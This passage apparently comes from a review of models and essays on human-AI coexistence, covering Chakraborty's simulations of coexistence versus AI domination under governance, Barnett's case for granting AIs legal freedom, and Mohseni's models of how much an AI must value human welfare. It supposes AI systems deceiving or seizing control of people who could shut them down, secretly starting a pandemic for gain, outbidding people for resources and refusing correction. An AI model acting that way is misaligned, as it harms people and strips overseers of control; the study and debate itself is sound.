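A stable state may also be bad for people. Chakraborty calls any resting point of the equations a "coexistence equilibrium", even if people do badly there. The proof also assumes that each connected person and AI system benefit equally from their connection. Even an AI that needed nothing from people would gain as much from them as they gained from it, so the proof cannot describe the case that worries Mohseni.

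Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler system with four quantities, and there the starting point does matter. Of 1,225 starting points, 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI, and 7 per cent to a state with little benefit for either side. Most starts with a low or moderate level of AI development led to coexistence, and most with a high level led to domination. (The similarity to Lo and Zhao's 52 per cent is a coincidence, since they varied the shocks and kept the start fixed.)

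In separate runs, an index of coexistence reached 0.99 with moderate governance and 0.32 with none. Very strict governance prevented domination but held the index at 0.35, because it also suppressed useful AI. Chakraborty describes these runs as illustrations and did not fit any of the numbers to real societies. The runs show that the equations can produce domination when there is no governance, but they can't be used to estimate how much governance a real country would need.

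### Would an independent AI have less reason to do harm?

Dependence can also cause conflict. An AI that relies on people who could switch it off has a reason to deceive them or take control of them. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that AI systems whose goals differ from ours will behave better if they can own property, make contracts and pursue those goals openly. The essay's example is an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. Stealing them might lead people to shut it down, so if it could legally earn money and buy paperclips, trade would serve it better.

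Mohseni credits Barnett with the broader argument that an AI which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. But Barnett's essay is mainly about legal freedom, and a legally free AI could still need people to run its power stations, which would give it a reason to keep the peace. Barnett is also writing about early AI systems too weak to overpower people. The fear of punishment that keeps the paperclip maker honest would do little to restrain an AI that nobody could punish.

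A critic in the comments doubted that legal freedom would work even for weaker systems, arguing that an AI that would gain by breaking a law will look for a way to do so unnoticed. Barnett replied that people with different goals often live together peacefully, and that researchers attribute war more to failures of bargaining than to differences in values. The critic answered that people live peacefully partly because they care about fitting in, which AI may not. The critic then imagined an AI that could double its wealth if its human partners in a contract fell ill and died, and suggested that it might secretly start a pandemic even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

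Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would lose nothing when it stopped trading with them. But competition for the same things is enough to harm people. An independent AI that wanted more land, energy or materials could outbid people for them without starting a war. Economic growth would make people cheaper to keep, but an AI that cared nothing for them would still have no reason to spend even a little on them.

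How much an independent AI would have to care about people to protect them depends on whether its goals have a limit. Suppose it gives human welfare a weight α and its own output a weight 1 − α. To leave people with x_h = 0.25 once they had no leverage, α would have to be at least 0.80 when the AI's capability κ is 10, and at least 0.997 when κ is 1,000. The figures depend on the units, but if the AI always wants more, the required α gets closer to 1 as its capability grows. The required α can stay well below 1 if the AI's goals can be satisfied, or if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

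Even an AI with modest goals might not leave people as free as they were. Mohseni adds a case in which people value both what they consume and their ability to correct AI. An AI that cared little for them could satisfy their material needs with few resources but still refuse correction because it would interfere with its goals.
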